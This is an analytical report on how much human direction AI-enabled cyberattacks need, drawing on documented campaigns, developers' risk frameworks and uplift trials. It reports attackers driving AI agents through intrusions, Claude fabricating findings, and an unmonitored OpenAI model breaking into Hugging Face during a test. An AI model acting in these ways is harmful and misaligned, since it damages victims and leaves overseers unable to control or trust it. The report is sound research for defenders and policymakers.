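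Results against better-protected targets are mixed. *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in multiple well-protected systems without a person directing each step. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra also barely beat GPT-5.6 Sol on evasion tasks (52% to 51%), even though its success rate in the multi-stage scenarios was more than double Sol's. If AI still has difficulty avoiding detection, a skilled person may still help considerably on a defended network, but these tests did not measure how much.

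## How much do people intervene in real AI-enabled attacks?

In the attacks that AI companies and security firms have documented, people usually choose the targets, check the results and collect the money, while AI does much of the other work. In a few cases, AI systems ran for hours or days without new instructions. Nobody knows how common either pattern is, because companies tend to publish their most striking cases and each observer sees only part of an attack.

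### What people decided in the GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known estimate comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025, the company detected a hacking group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort.

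The people's part consisted mainly of a few decisions:

- They chose the targets.
- They approved the move from reconnaissance to active attack.
- They authorised the use of stolen credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to get further into a network.
- They decided which data to take and keep.

Anthropic estimated in its public summary that people intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". That figure isn't comparable with the median tester's 44 interventions in the penetration-testing trial, because the 44 include every intervention, however trivial, while Anthropic counted only important decisions.

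The attackers also had to check Claude's work, because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers this need for checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Catching a false finding is a substantive correction, because the next step of the attack may depend on that finding.

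### Where the 80–90% figure comes from

Anthropic inferred the percentage from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person to have typed each instruction. But Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so the figure is a less reliable measure of human work across the whole operation.

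The estimate may leave out much of the human work. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people did the hardest part, which was building the software framework that directed Claude. Anthropic also found signs that the group handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions. If the estimate excludes building the framework and the other teams' work, people did more than 10% to 20% of the whole operation.

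The percentage also depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. If the shortest human and AI times in each example occurred together, and likewise the longest, people contributed about 3% to 5% of the total working time. Klein used another measure, saying that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

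Outside experts questioned how much anyone could conclude from the report. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that outsiders didn't know how often people had to intervene, how reliable Claude's results were, or which tasks standard tools could have done just as well. The last point matters for uplift because attackers were automating parts of their work long before language models existed. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no technical evidence that defenders could use, and said the techniques were all familiar. Klein replied that the company had shared such evidence privately.

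CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checks Claude's output or sends Claude back to work. These objections make the 80–90% figure hard to verify, but they don't show that it is too high.

### Why a share of actions is not a share of success

Anthropic's percentage covers the whole campaign, in which most of the targeted organisations had no confirmed intrusion, so we can't use it to explain why the few successful intrusions worked.

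Even in a successful attack, the share of actions a person performed is a poor measure of how much the attack depended on them. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 actions, 995 by an AI and five by a person. If a mistake in any of those five would have ended the attack, it depended on the person, who performed only 0.5% of the actions. It also depended on the AI if nobody had time to perform the other 995. Since the attack needed both, dividing the credit into percentages makes no sense. A more useful measure is how much less often such attacks would succeed without the person, which is the difference *B* − *A* introduced at the start. Anthropic had no group of similar attacks without human decisions to use for this comparison.

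In a 2026 case, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran an agent based on a DeepSeek model and also attacked some targets manually. Across both methods, the attacker tried to break into more than 460 targets. According to Unit 42, the agent did hundreds of hours' worth of target analysis in minutes but didn't compromise any of its intended targets. The confirmed successes all came from the manual campaigns, in which the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The agent's share of the work therefore depends on whether it is measured by analysis or by confirmed break-ins.

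This was not a controlled comparison, because the agent and the person exploited different software flaws on different targets. Unit 42 thinks the agent would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. The attacker had also given an AI coding tool access to folders used for developing attacks, so AI may have helped with some of the "manual" work. The investigators could not count everything, because the attacker had deleted one list of targets.

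The agent also mistakenly exposed the attacker's entire workspace to the internet, including logs and target lists, and Unit 42 found it. This did the attacker far more harm than a failed break-in would have. A person watching more closely might have prevented it.

### Espionage and ordinary crime in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some attackers only asked Claude to help write code. Others left several agents to attack multiple victims for hours or days with little supervision. Anthropic found that people were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them. The company selected the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show what a typical attacker does.

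| Group | Purpose | What people did | What ran with little or no supervision | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian espionage | Chose each target, adjusted automated workflows | Scheduled collection of data from victims' accounts | More than 20 organisations targeted |
| GTG-10007 | Espionage by a Chinese-speaking group | Took part in intrusions, used the results | Scheduled collection of public documents by 13 agents | About 50 organisations targeted |
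| GTG-50014 | Data theft and extortion | Set general goals, demanded payment | Nearly all the work in one large theft | More than a terabyte stolen from one company |
| GTG-50020 | Data theft and extortion | Set the scope for each target | Some attacks on web applications | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days |
| GTG-15001 | Deceptive dating apps | Made video calls, followed users on social media | Conversations by more than 4,700 AI personas | At least 25,000 users |

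How much people intervened varied within a single group, GTG-20006, so neither "human-in-the-loop" nor "fully automated" describes its whole operation. In its intrusions, a person made each targeting decision. Its phishing workflows were automated, and people stepped in mainly to refine them. Other jobs ran on a schedule with nobody involved.

GTG-10007's AI workflows examined organisations in many countries, but its operators reserved their hands-on work for victims in China. Two of the operators were undergraduates, so the people behind an espionage operation aren't necessarily experienced professionals.

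The criminals in GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, often gave an agent a general goal and left it to work out the details. Anthropic says that very often the operator may not have understood the victim's systems. After breaking into one software provider, the criminals took access data belonging to more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

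Spies may have more reason than extortionists to keep a person involved. A spy may need information from one particular ministry, while an extortionist can move on to another company if an AI agent fails. But these cases are too few to establish a general difference, especially since both espionage groups also automated a great deal.

More autonomous attacks were not reliably more harmful. Anthropic describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes", and people directed every step of several of the most serious compromises it reports. In its view, autonomy mainly makes operations faster, larger and cheaper, while the damage to each victim depends on many other factors.

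*AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a criminal campaign with even less human direction. Researchers at the security company Check Point found it when they examined attackers' installations of an AI tool called ARTEX. The tool's agents produced more than 400,000 messages across 292 targets, or about 1,400 per target. The attacker sent no instructions after the initial setup, so the campaign meets the definition of a fully automated attack. But we can't tell from the number of messages how many of the targets the agents broke into, and the researchers found that such agents still make mistakes.

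### Paying people to seem real

The dating-app case shows that human labour can still be valuable in a largely automated scam. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 apps and advertised them as fully human. Claude ran the AI personas, which produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks of April 2026. The apps had at least 25,000 users, so the average was no more than about 94 messages per user, enough for a real conversation with many of them.

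The studio also recruited gig workers and mixed their profiles with the AI ones, with roughly one worker for every three personas. The workers' presence made the apps seem genuine, and they made live video calls and followed users' social media accounts, which Claude could not do.

The workers also sent text messages, but they contributed little to the writing. Another AI model suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one. Counting every message a person sent would therefore overstate how much the workers wrote. Their main value to the studio was that users could see and hear a real person.

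Anthropic compares the operation with a 2025 operation in which a chatbot wrote dating messages for other scammers to use. By 2026, the studio's personas could hold the conversation themselves. Two cases don't establish a trend, but the change fits the experiments and simulations in which AI took over much of a scam's conversation.

### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

A larger set of cases looks less dramatic. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

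Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare their attacks. About 67% used it to develop malicious software, while only 6.5% (54 accounts) used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a network. Since 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, which can act on its own, many attackers evidently had an agent but used it mainly to write code. They may have carried out the rest of the attack by hand or with ordinary software, or never reached that stage.

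Attackers shifted their use of AI towards later stages of an attack during the year covered by Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). Between the first and second six months, their use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while their use of it for phishing fell by 8.6%. The share of attackers whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

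That rise doesn't show that people were intervening less, because the risk score doesn't count how often a person stepped in. It combines the attacker's intent and skill, the model's ability to help, and the actual or potential harm. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also chose accounts with enough detail to identify techniques, so the 832 accounts are not a random sample even of Anthropic's banned users.

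Guru and colleagues return to GTG-1002, which received the maximum risk score of 100. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used. It stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage after another. Guru and colleagues describe the final download of stolen data as directed by a person. In an example from Anthropic's original report, Claude downloads the data autonomously and a person approves what to take. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a person can order a download that an AI performs. But a researcher counting interventions could classify that step as either human or automated.

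### A fraud group whose emails got worse

Removing people can also weaken an attack. A fraud group called TA4903 used to impersonate US government bodies in sophisticated phishing emails. Since the group adopted AI, the text of its AI-generated emails often doesn't match the subject lines and attachments, and some of the emails have no text at all. Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the security company Proofpoint, described these problems at a conference in Dublin on 11 November 2026, as reported in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026).

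Anyone who glanced at an empty email before sending it would notice the problem. The group may not need to check every email. If a fault in its system affects a whole batch, checking a few samples could be enough to catch it, with almost no effort per email.

The emails in the 2024 experiment came from a tool that experts had carefully built and tested. TA4903's results suggest that a less careful attacker can adopt AI and still send emails with obvious faults, and Larson concluded that "AI is only as good as its operator".

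She went further and said that AI had made attacks less effective in many cases. Her phishing examples support only a narrower claim about the quality of the emails, because they don't include click-through rates or victims' losses. She also accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and easier to scale. If TA4903 now sends many more emails, it could be earning more despite the errors.

### What criminals discuss on forums

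Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs that ordinary cybercriminals were adopting AI. They drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They considered two ways AI might change cybercrime. In the more disruptive one, a single person could buy a package that automates the work of a whole criminal gang. In the milder one, which they call vibercrime, coding assistants would let more beginners take part without changing how the business works.

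They found little evidence of widespread disruption of either kind. People who could already program used AI to look up code and check for errors. Beginners got little from it, because they could already use ready-made scripts, and many valued the company of other hackers as much as the technical knowledge. AI made more of a difference in activities that criminals had already automated heavily, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some romance scams. Criminals also used it to write the first emails to potential victims.

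AI is not the first technology to reduce the need for people in cybercrime. Before language models appeared, some forms of cybercrime already ran largely on automated tools and needed only a few low-paid workers with almost no technical skill. Hughes and colleagues identify the dull work of administration, moving money and dealing with customers as a major barrier to growth, and an AI that writes better code doesn't remove it.

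The findings of Hughes and colleagues seem hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. The two differ partly because they cover different people. Hughes and colleagues excluded state hackers and serious organised crime groups, while Anthropic chose its most notable cases. A few attackers could be gaining a great deal from AI while most forum users gain little. The forum study also appeared in March 2026, before many of the operations in Anthropic's September report, and the use of AI in attacks may have grown since.

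### What each observer can see

No observer has a complete record of what people and AI did in a large number of attacks.

| Observer | What they can see | What they usually miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Requests to its own models and the answers | Work done with other tools, and often the effect on victims |
| Investigators who find an attacker's files | Detailed logs of one operation | Deleted files, and attackers who leave nothing exposed |
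| Email security company | Messages sent to its customers | How the attacker produced them |
| Forum researchers | What criminals discuss, buy and sell | Private planning, and attackers who don't use the forums |

Even a single case can have large gaps. The dating-app studio used Claude for its personas but other companies' models for suggested replies and images, so no single AI company handled all the automated work. Individual conversations also did not reveal to Claude's safeguards how the studio made its money.

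How cases are discovered can also bias the evidence. An AI company that publishes its most novel cases will probably make attacks look more autonomous than they usually are. Investigators who depend on attackers leaving files exposed will see a disproportionate number of careless attackers. An email security company can easily notice AI when the text is missing or doesn't fit the subject, but a good AI-written email may look like any other. These biases could explain much of the disagreement between Anthropic and Proofpoint, and they make it unclear how often an average criminal intervenes.

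### How much malicious email does AI write?

Estimates based on large collections of emails avoid the problem of hand-picked cases. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) used data from the security company Barracuda Networks to estimate that language models had generated at least 51% of the spam in their dataset by April 2025. The figure was at least 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as someone like a manager or supplier to get money or information. Asaf Cidon, a member of the team, told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that almost all earlier research on the subject had been "extremely anecdotal and speculative".

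The 51% figure comes from inferring AI authorship from an email's text, which doesn't show how much a person contributed. A person may have written a draft and asked a model to correct the grammar. A model may have written the draft and a person changed a few words. Or a system may have written and sent the email with nobody reading it. All three emails could be classified as AI-generated, so the 51% is not the share of spam that criminals send without human help.

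Hao and colleagues found signs that attackers often use language models to polish emails and to produce several versions of the same message. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails, not changing their strategies. When an attacker has a model polish a draft, the person writes and the AI makes minor edits, which reverses the usual roles in the phishing experiments.

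Because one attacker can use AI to produce many versions of an email, the share of emails written with AI can differ greatly from the share of attackers who use it. If one of 50 campaigns used AI to produce and send 510 emails, and the other 49 sent ten human-written emails each, AI would account for 51% of the 1,000 emails but only 2% of the campaigns. The true figures are unknown, but a few busy senders could account for much of the AI-written spam.

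The lower figure for business email compromise might mean that criminals prefer to write more targeted fraud themselves, but both figures are minimums, so the true gap could be smaller or larger. The figures are also more than a year and a half old, and language models have become much better and cheaper since April 2025.

Text-message scams present the same difficulty. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam messages that people posted on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to get the recipient to reply. ChatGPT became widely available at about the same time, but the researchers could not tell human-written messages from AI-written ones or estimate how much AI had contributed. They think such campaigns may combine human operators with AI-written scripts.

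## How do governments and AI developers treat human involvement?

AI developers mostly set their risk thresholds by how much a model could add to severe harm, whether it helps a person attack or carries out the attack itself. OpenAI reserves its highest cyber risk level for models that can act without a person, while Google dropped its separate level for automation. California law gives human involvement more weight than either company does, counting a cyberattack as a catastrophic AI risk only when no person meaningfully supervises the AI. Ordinary phishing falls below almost all of these thresholds because they are meant for much larger disasters.

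### OpenAI's two cyber levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the High level for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches the Critical level if it can do either of these things:

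- find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal

A shortage of skilled people is one bottleneck a model could remove, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level while people still take part in the attacks. The Critical level depends on what the model can do without them. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

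OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements, turns these levels into the upper two of three tiers. It describes the middle tier as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", achieved by removing the same bottlenecks. Automation is therefore one way of providing uplift. The lowest tier covers help with known methods of attack, and its examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations. A criminal who used a model to polish phishing emails to a dozen companies would probably fall in that tier.

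The *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of severe harm also leaves out most phishing. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At the $136 per successful attack that Heiding and colleagues assumed, even $100 billion in damage would take more than 700 million successful attacks. In 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework because persuasion did not meet the criteria for severe harm.

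### Why OpenAI split "Model Autonomy"

OpenAI's original framework, from 2023, had a category called Model Autonomy, which OpenAI split up in 2025. The ability to speed up AI research became its own category, with its own danger levels, because OpenAI considered it a distinct risk that needed different tests. Two other abilities became subjects for further research, because OpenAI did not think it understood well enough how they would lead to harm. One is a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help. The other, "long-range autonomy", is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

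The cyber levels thus cover what a malicious person could do with an autonomous model, while long-range autonomy also covers what the model might do against everyone's wishes. This affects which safeguards count. OpenAI accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as a possible reason to think a misaligned model, one that pursues the wrong goals, can't cause severe harm. It does not list that reason for malicious users, who can do the missing work themselves.

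*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, identifies the cyber thresholds as a particular concern. Where OpenAI sets the High threshold is especially important for cybersecurity because it is the only category in which reaching High also triggers safeguards against misalignment.

### Google's merged level

Google once had separate cyber capability levels for automating attacks and for helping a person carry them out. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) placed a model at the automation level if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly protected organisations, and at the other level if it could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks. Version 2.0 (2025) kept the automation level, but a model now reached the other level if it could reduce the cost or resources needed for a high-impact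 attack by a factor of ten or more.

Version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced both levels with one, "Cyber uplift level 1", which remains in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches this level if it provides enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. This explains the higher threshold but doesn't explain why automation no longer has its own level.

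A model that automated thousands of petty break-ins would have crossed the old automation threshold, but it crosses the merged one only if the total harm is severe. The benefit of the merger is that nobody has to decide whether an attack is still "fully automated" if a person approves one step.

Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. A model that gives criminals nothing beyond what a free competing model already offers could therefore still reach the level. Google considers competing models later, when it decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable.

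Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see whether a model is approaching the level, giving the model extra tools and computing power where appropriate. If a result exceeds an alert threshold, internal and external experts assess the model more closely. Exceeding the threshold does not mean that the model has reached the level, and Google may raise the threshold if it concludes that the model is still far below that level.

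### Anthropic, the EU and California

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic listed cyber operations as an area to investigate but set no formal threshold. It watched for models that could significantly enhance sophisticated, destructive attacks or automate them, so the policy covered both AI that helps a person and AI that acts without one.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It describes the February 2026 version as a substantial update. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and published risk reports.

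The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It treats cyber offence as a risk if a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact of their operations, for example by automating the search for flaws or scaling up attacks. OpenAI uses nearly the same words in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The code leaves the danger threshold to developers, who must define measurable tiers and test their models against them. Their methods may include studies of how much a model helps people.

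California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act draws the sharpest distinction based on human involvement. Under the Act, a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage counts as a catastrophic risk if the AI acted with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per target campaign. On a plain reading, a far more destructive attack with the same amount of human direction might fall outside this part of the definition.

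| Document | What sets the line | Help to a person or action without one? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks | Both |
| OpenAI, Critical | Finding and exploiting flaws unaided, or attacking from a high-level goal | Action without a person |
| Google, 2026 | Enough uplift to add severe expected harm | Help, which can include automation |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | No formal line, but investigation of enhanced or automated attacks | Both |
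| EU code | Tiers that each developer defines | Both |
| California law | A very large cyberattack without meaningful human involvement | Action without a person |

### What it took to call a model Critical

OpenAI's Astra shows how a developer applies such a line. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level of cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, and the company linked their growing cyber abilities to their ability to work longer without help. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

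In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra was. It gave three main kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
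- On a newer set of 20 serious flaws, it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- In assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working attacks.

The perfect score is the weakest of these results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have seen some of the older flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from the past and used that instead. The newer set avoids this problem because it contains only flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff.

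All three bear mainly on finding and exploiting flaws, not on carrying out a whole attack against a defended organisation. Either ability is enough to reach Critical, so OpenAI's conclusion is compatible with Irregular's finding of no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems is largely a matter of judgment. OpenAI accepts this and describes its decisions as holistic. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, since attackers may find better ways to use it.

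It is unclear what "without human intervention" means in the expert-led assessments. Astra's success is good evidence that it can work independently if the experts only set the task and checked the result. But if they also guided it past difficulties, the assessments tested the model and the experts together.

The framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run until August 28. It released Astra on September 3 with limited access to the model's strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

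OpenAI had meanwhile decided to change the framework itself. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. It did so partly because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. When Astra was released, the rewrite had not changed the Critical threshold, and the system card still used the same two conditions.

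### From three kinds of test to mostly one

In 2024, Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* separately tested automated phishing, help to human attackers and autonomous attacks. It used Meta's own Llama 3 models, including one with 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and one with 70 billion.

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated spear phishing | A model tried to deceive a simulated victim, and another model judged the conversation | Success in 24% of attempts for the 70-billion version and 14% for the 405-billion version |
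| Help to human attackers | 62 Meta employees, half of them experts, attempted one hacking challenge without a language model and another with the larger version | No significant improvement for experts or novices |
| Autonomous attacks | The models tried to break into a simulated network, in 20 runs for the smaller version and 23 for the larger | No successful break-ins |

The phishing victims were AI models, so the percentages don't predict how people would respond. In the trial with employees, everyone used the language model second, after about an hour of practice on a similar challenge. Practice could have made the model look more helpful than it was, and tiredness could have made it look less helpful. All 23 autonomous runs failed, which rules out a high success rate but not an occasional success. Even a model that succeeded 12% of the time would fail all 23 runs about one time in 20.

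The three tests also used different tasks and measures of success, so subtracting one result from another can't show what a person adds to the AI (*B* − *A*). The phishing test had no human-edited messages, and the employees did not attempt the simulated network that the models attacked alone. Separating the kinds of risk was still useful because it showed that the models could be moderately persuasive in conversation but could not break into a network.

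Developers' tests have since become much harder. For Astra, OpenAI used four public benchmarks and two internal ones, along with the expert-led assessments and outside testing by Irregular. It retired two older sets of tests that it had used to identify High models, because newer models had nearly reached the maximum scores. The benchmarks measure what the AI can do in an automated test, and most focus on finding or exploiting flaws. A company can repeat such tests for each new model much faster than it can organise a trial with human participants. But the scores do not measure how much more a person could achieve with the same model.

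The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends a broader approach. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), its first report on applying frontier AI frameworks to one kind of risk, advises companies to describe particular attackers and attacks, then identify the stages at which AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage. A model might provide that help even if it could not complete the whole attack.

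### What governments expected, and what happened

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, which judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. The NCSC expected skilled attackers to automate parts of their attacks but still need to be involved. On the scale that UK intelligence assessments use, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%.

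It also expected AI to strengthen methods attackers already used. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* lists researching victims, finding software flaws, developing malware, and social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping an attacker. In the cases that Anthropic and others have published since then, attackers mostly used AI for familiar work.

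The forecast about skilled people has held up less well. The data thieves who gave agents only general goals and the unattended campaign that Check Point found both weaken it, though neither shows that advanced attacks succeed without any human direction. The Hugging Face incident challenges it more strongly because AI agents compromised a real company's systems without any attacker asking them to. This shows that a skilled attacker's guidance is not always necessary, but the incident happened during a cyber test, so it does not show that criminals can do the same at will.

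The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, concluded that AI could assist with many stages of an attack but could not reliably complete long attacks without people. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's simulated corporate attack unaided. However, even the stronger May version failed some of its attempts, which is consistent with the report's conclusion about reliability.

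### Is full automation the decisive line?

The case for treating full automation as decisive is that the number of skilled criminals limits the number of attacks as long as each attack needs a skilled person's attention. A gang with ten such people, each working eight hours a day, could manage 40 intrusions a day if each intrusion took two hours of one person's attention. If intrusions took none, the limit would be computing power, money or the supply of targets. OpenAI's concern with bottlenecks and the NCSC's interest in whether skilled attackers would have to stay involved both reflect this argument.

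Critics of such a line can reply that most of the change may come before full automation. If each intrusion takes 20 minutes of attention, the same gang can manage 240 a day. At the roughly $85 that the AI Security Institute spent on a long test run, 240 runs would cost about $20,400 a day. Money could therefore limit the gang more than staff time does, even while each intrusion still needs 20 minutes of human work.

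They can also point out that a test of the AI alone may miss a dangerous model. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and the model succeeds 99% of the time at 31 of them but only 5% of the time at the other. Tested alone, it completes the whole attack about 4% of the time. If a person's help at that one step raises the success rate there to 90%, the two together complete the attack about 66% of the time. Something similar may have happened in the penetration-testing trial, where most people with an agent reached internal machines but the agent alone did not.

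The counterargument is that criminals may not have anyone who can solve the hard step. If only a few hundred people in the world could solve it, such attacks would stay rare. A developer with a lower threshold for uplift, such as OpenAI's High level, can also apply safeguards before the model can work without human help.

How convincing this argument is depends on what help the AI needs. In the penetration-testing trial, one tester told a stalled agent to search more widely, which takes far less expertise than finding the way in. The agents in RAND's second study needed no expert guidance at all. A scarcity of experts also offers little protection when an attacker needs only one success. Someone who wants to shut down a particular power grid can have an expert supervise a single attack rather than run hundreds.

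The labour argument is therefore strongest for fraud and extortion, where criminals profit from volume, and weakest for attacks on a few valuable targets. Full automation also creates a separate danger, because a model that can attack without a person might do so without anyone wanting it to. Full automation is therefore a sensible trigger for extra safeguards on top of those for uplift, as in OpenAI's framework. It is a poor minimum condition because, in the 32-step example, California's definition might cover the 4% of attempts that succeed without a person but not those that succeed only with human help.

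## What should an assessor measure to judge uplift?

An assessor should test the AI both alone and with a person, against the same kind of target, and should count attempts and costs as well as successes. Testing only one arrangement can make a dangerous system look harmless, or an attack that scales easily look limited. The assessor should also choose the baseline carefully, because the same AI-written emails can look several times better than one baseline and no better than another.

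### How testing one arrangement misleads

An assessor who tests an AI agent only on its own may far underestimate the damage a criminal with some skill could do with it. In the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues, the unaided agent never reached an internal machine, but 13 of the 20 people who worked with the same agent did.

Part of that error would come from running the agent only once. If an agent fails in all of *n* runs, the results rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, only success rates above

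1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

At 95% confidence, one failed run rules out only success rates above 95%. Ten failures in a row rule out rates above 26%, and it takes 59 to rule out rates above 5%. More fully automated runs would still not measure what the agent can do with human help, because an agent that always stalls at one step may succeed whenever somebody helps it past that step.

An assessor who tests only people with AI help can make the opposite mistake. If Heiding and colleagues had sent only the edited phishing emails, they would have recorded a 56% click-through rate and up to 4 minutes 24 seconds of editing per message. At that pace, reaching 1,000 people would take up to 73 hours of skilled work. But the unedited emails got 54%, so an attacker could skip the editing. Even if each automated message took a minute of human time, as the researchers assumed, 1,000 messages would take only 17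 hours. An assessor who treated the editing time as a limit on the attack would have estimated its success rate about right but its scale far too low.

People can also make an AI look less capable than it is. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The novices with models were about four times as accurate, but the models alone often did better still. A trial with only the novices would have measured how much they gained, but not how much more someone could gain by relying on the model completely. The models dated from 2025, and answering biology questions differs from breaking into a network. Still, the agent in the penetration-testing trial also scored higher alone than the average tester who had its help.

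Running an AI alone is usually much cheaper than recruiting skilled people, so an assessor with a small budget could run the AI alone many times, bring in a person only when it stalls, and log what the person does. That would show how often a little help rescues a failing attempt. Some runs would still need a person from the start, to measure how often people spoil an attempt that was going well.

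### How 54% against 12% became "AI versus human"

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) put the click-through rate of AI-automated phishing at 54%, against 12% for "standard attempts", and called this a 4.5-fold increase. In the same passage, Microsoft said AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. These figures all match those of Heiding and colleagues, whose 2024 experiment is almost certainly the source.

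Microsoft's wording is accurate if "standard attempts" means generic spam, which is what the 12% group received. But the passage leaves out the group that received emails from human experts, 54% of whom also clicked. Without that result, readers could easily take "standard" to mean "written by a person".

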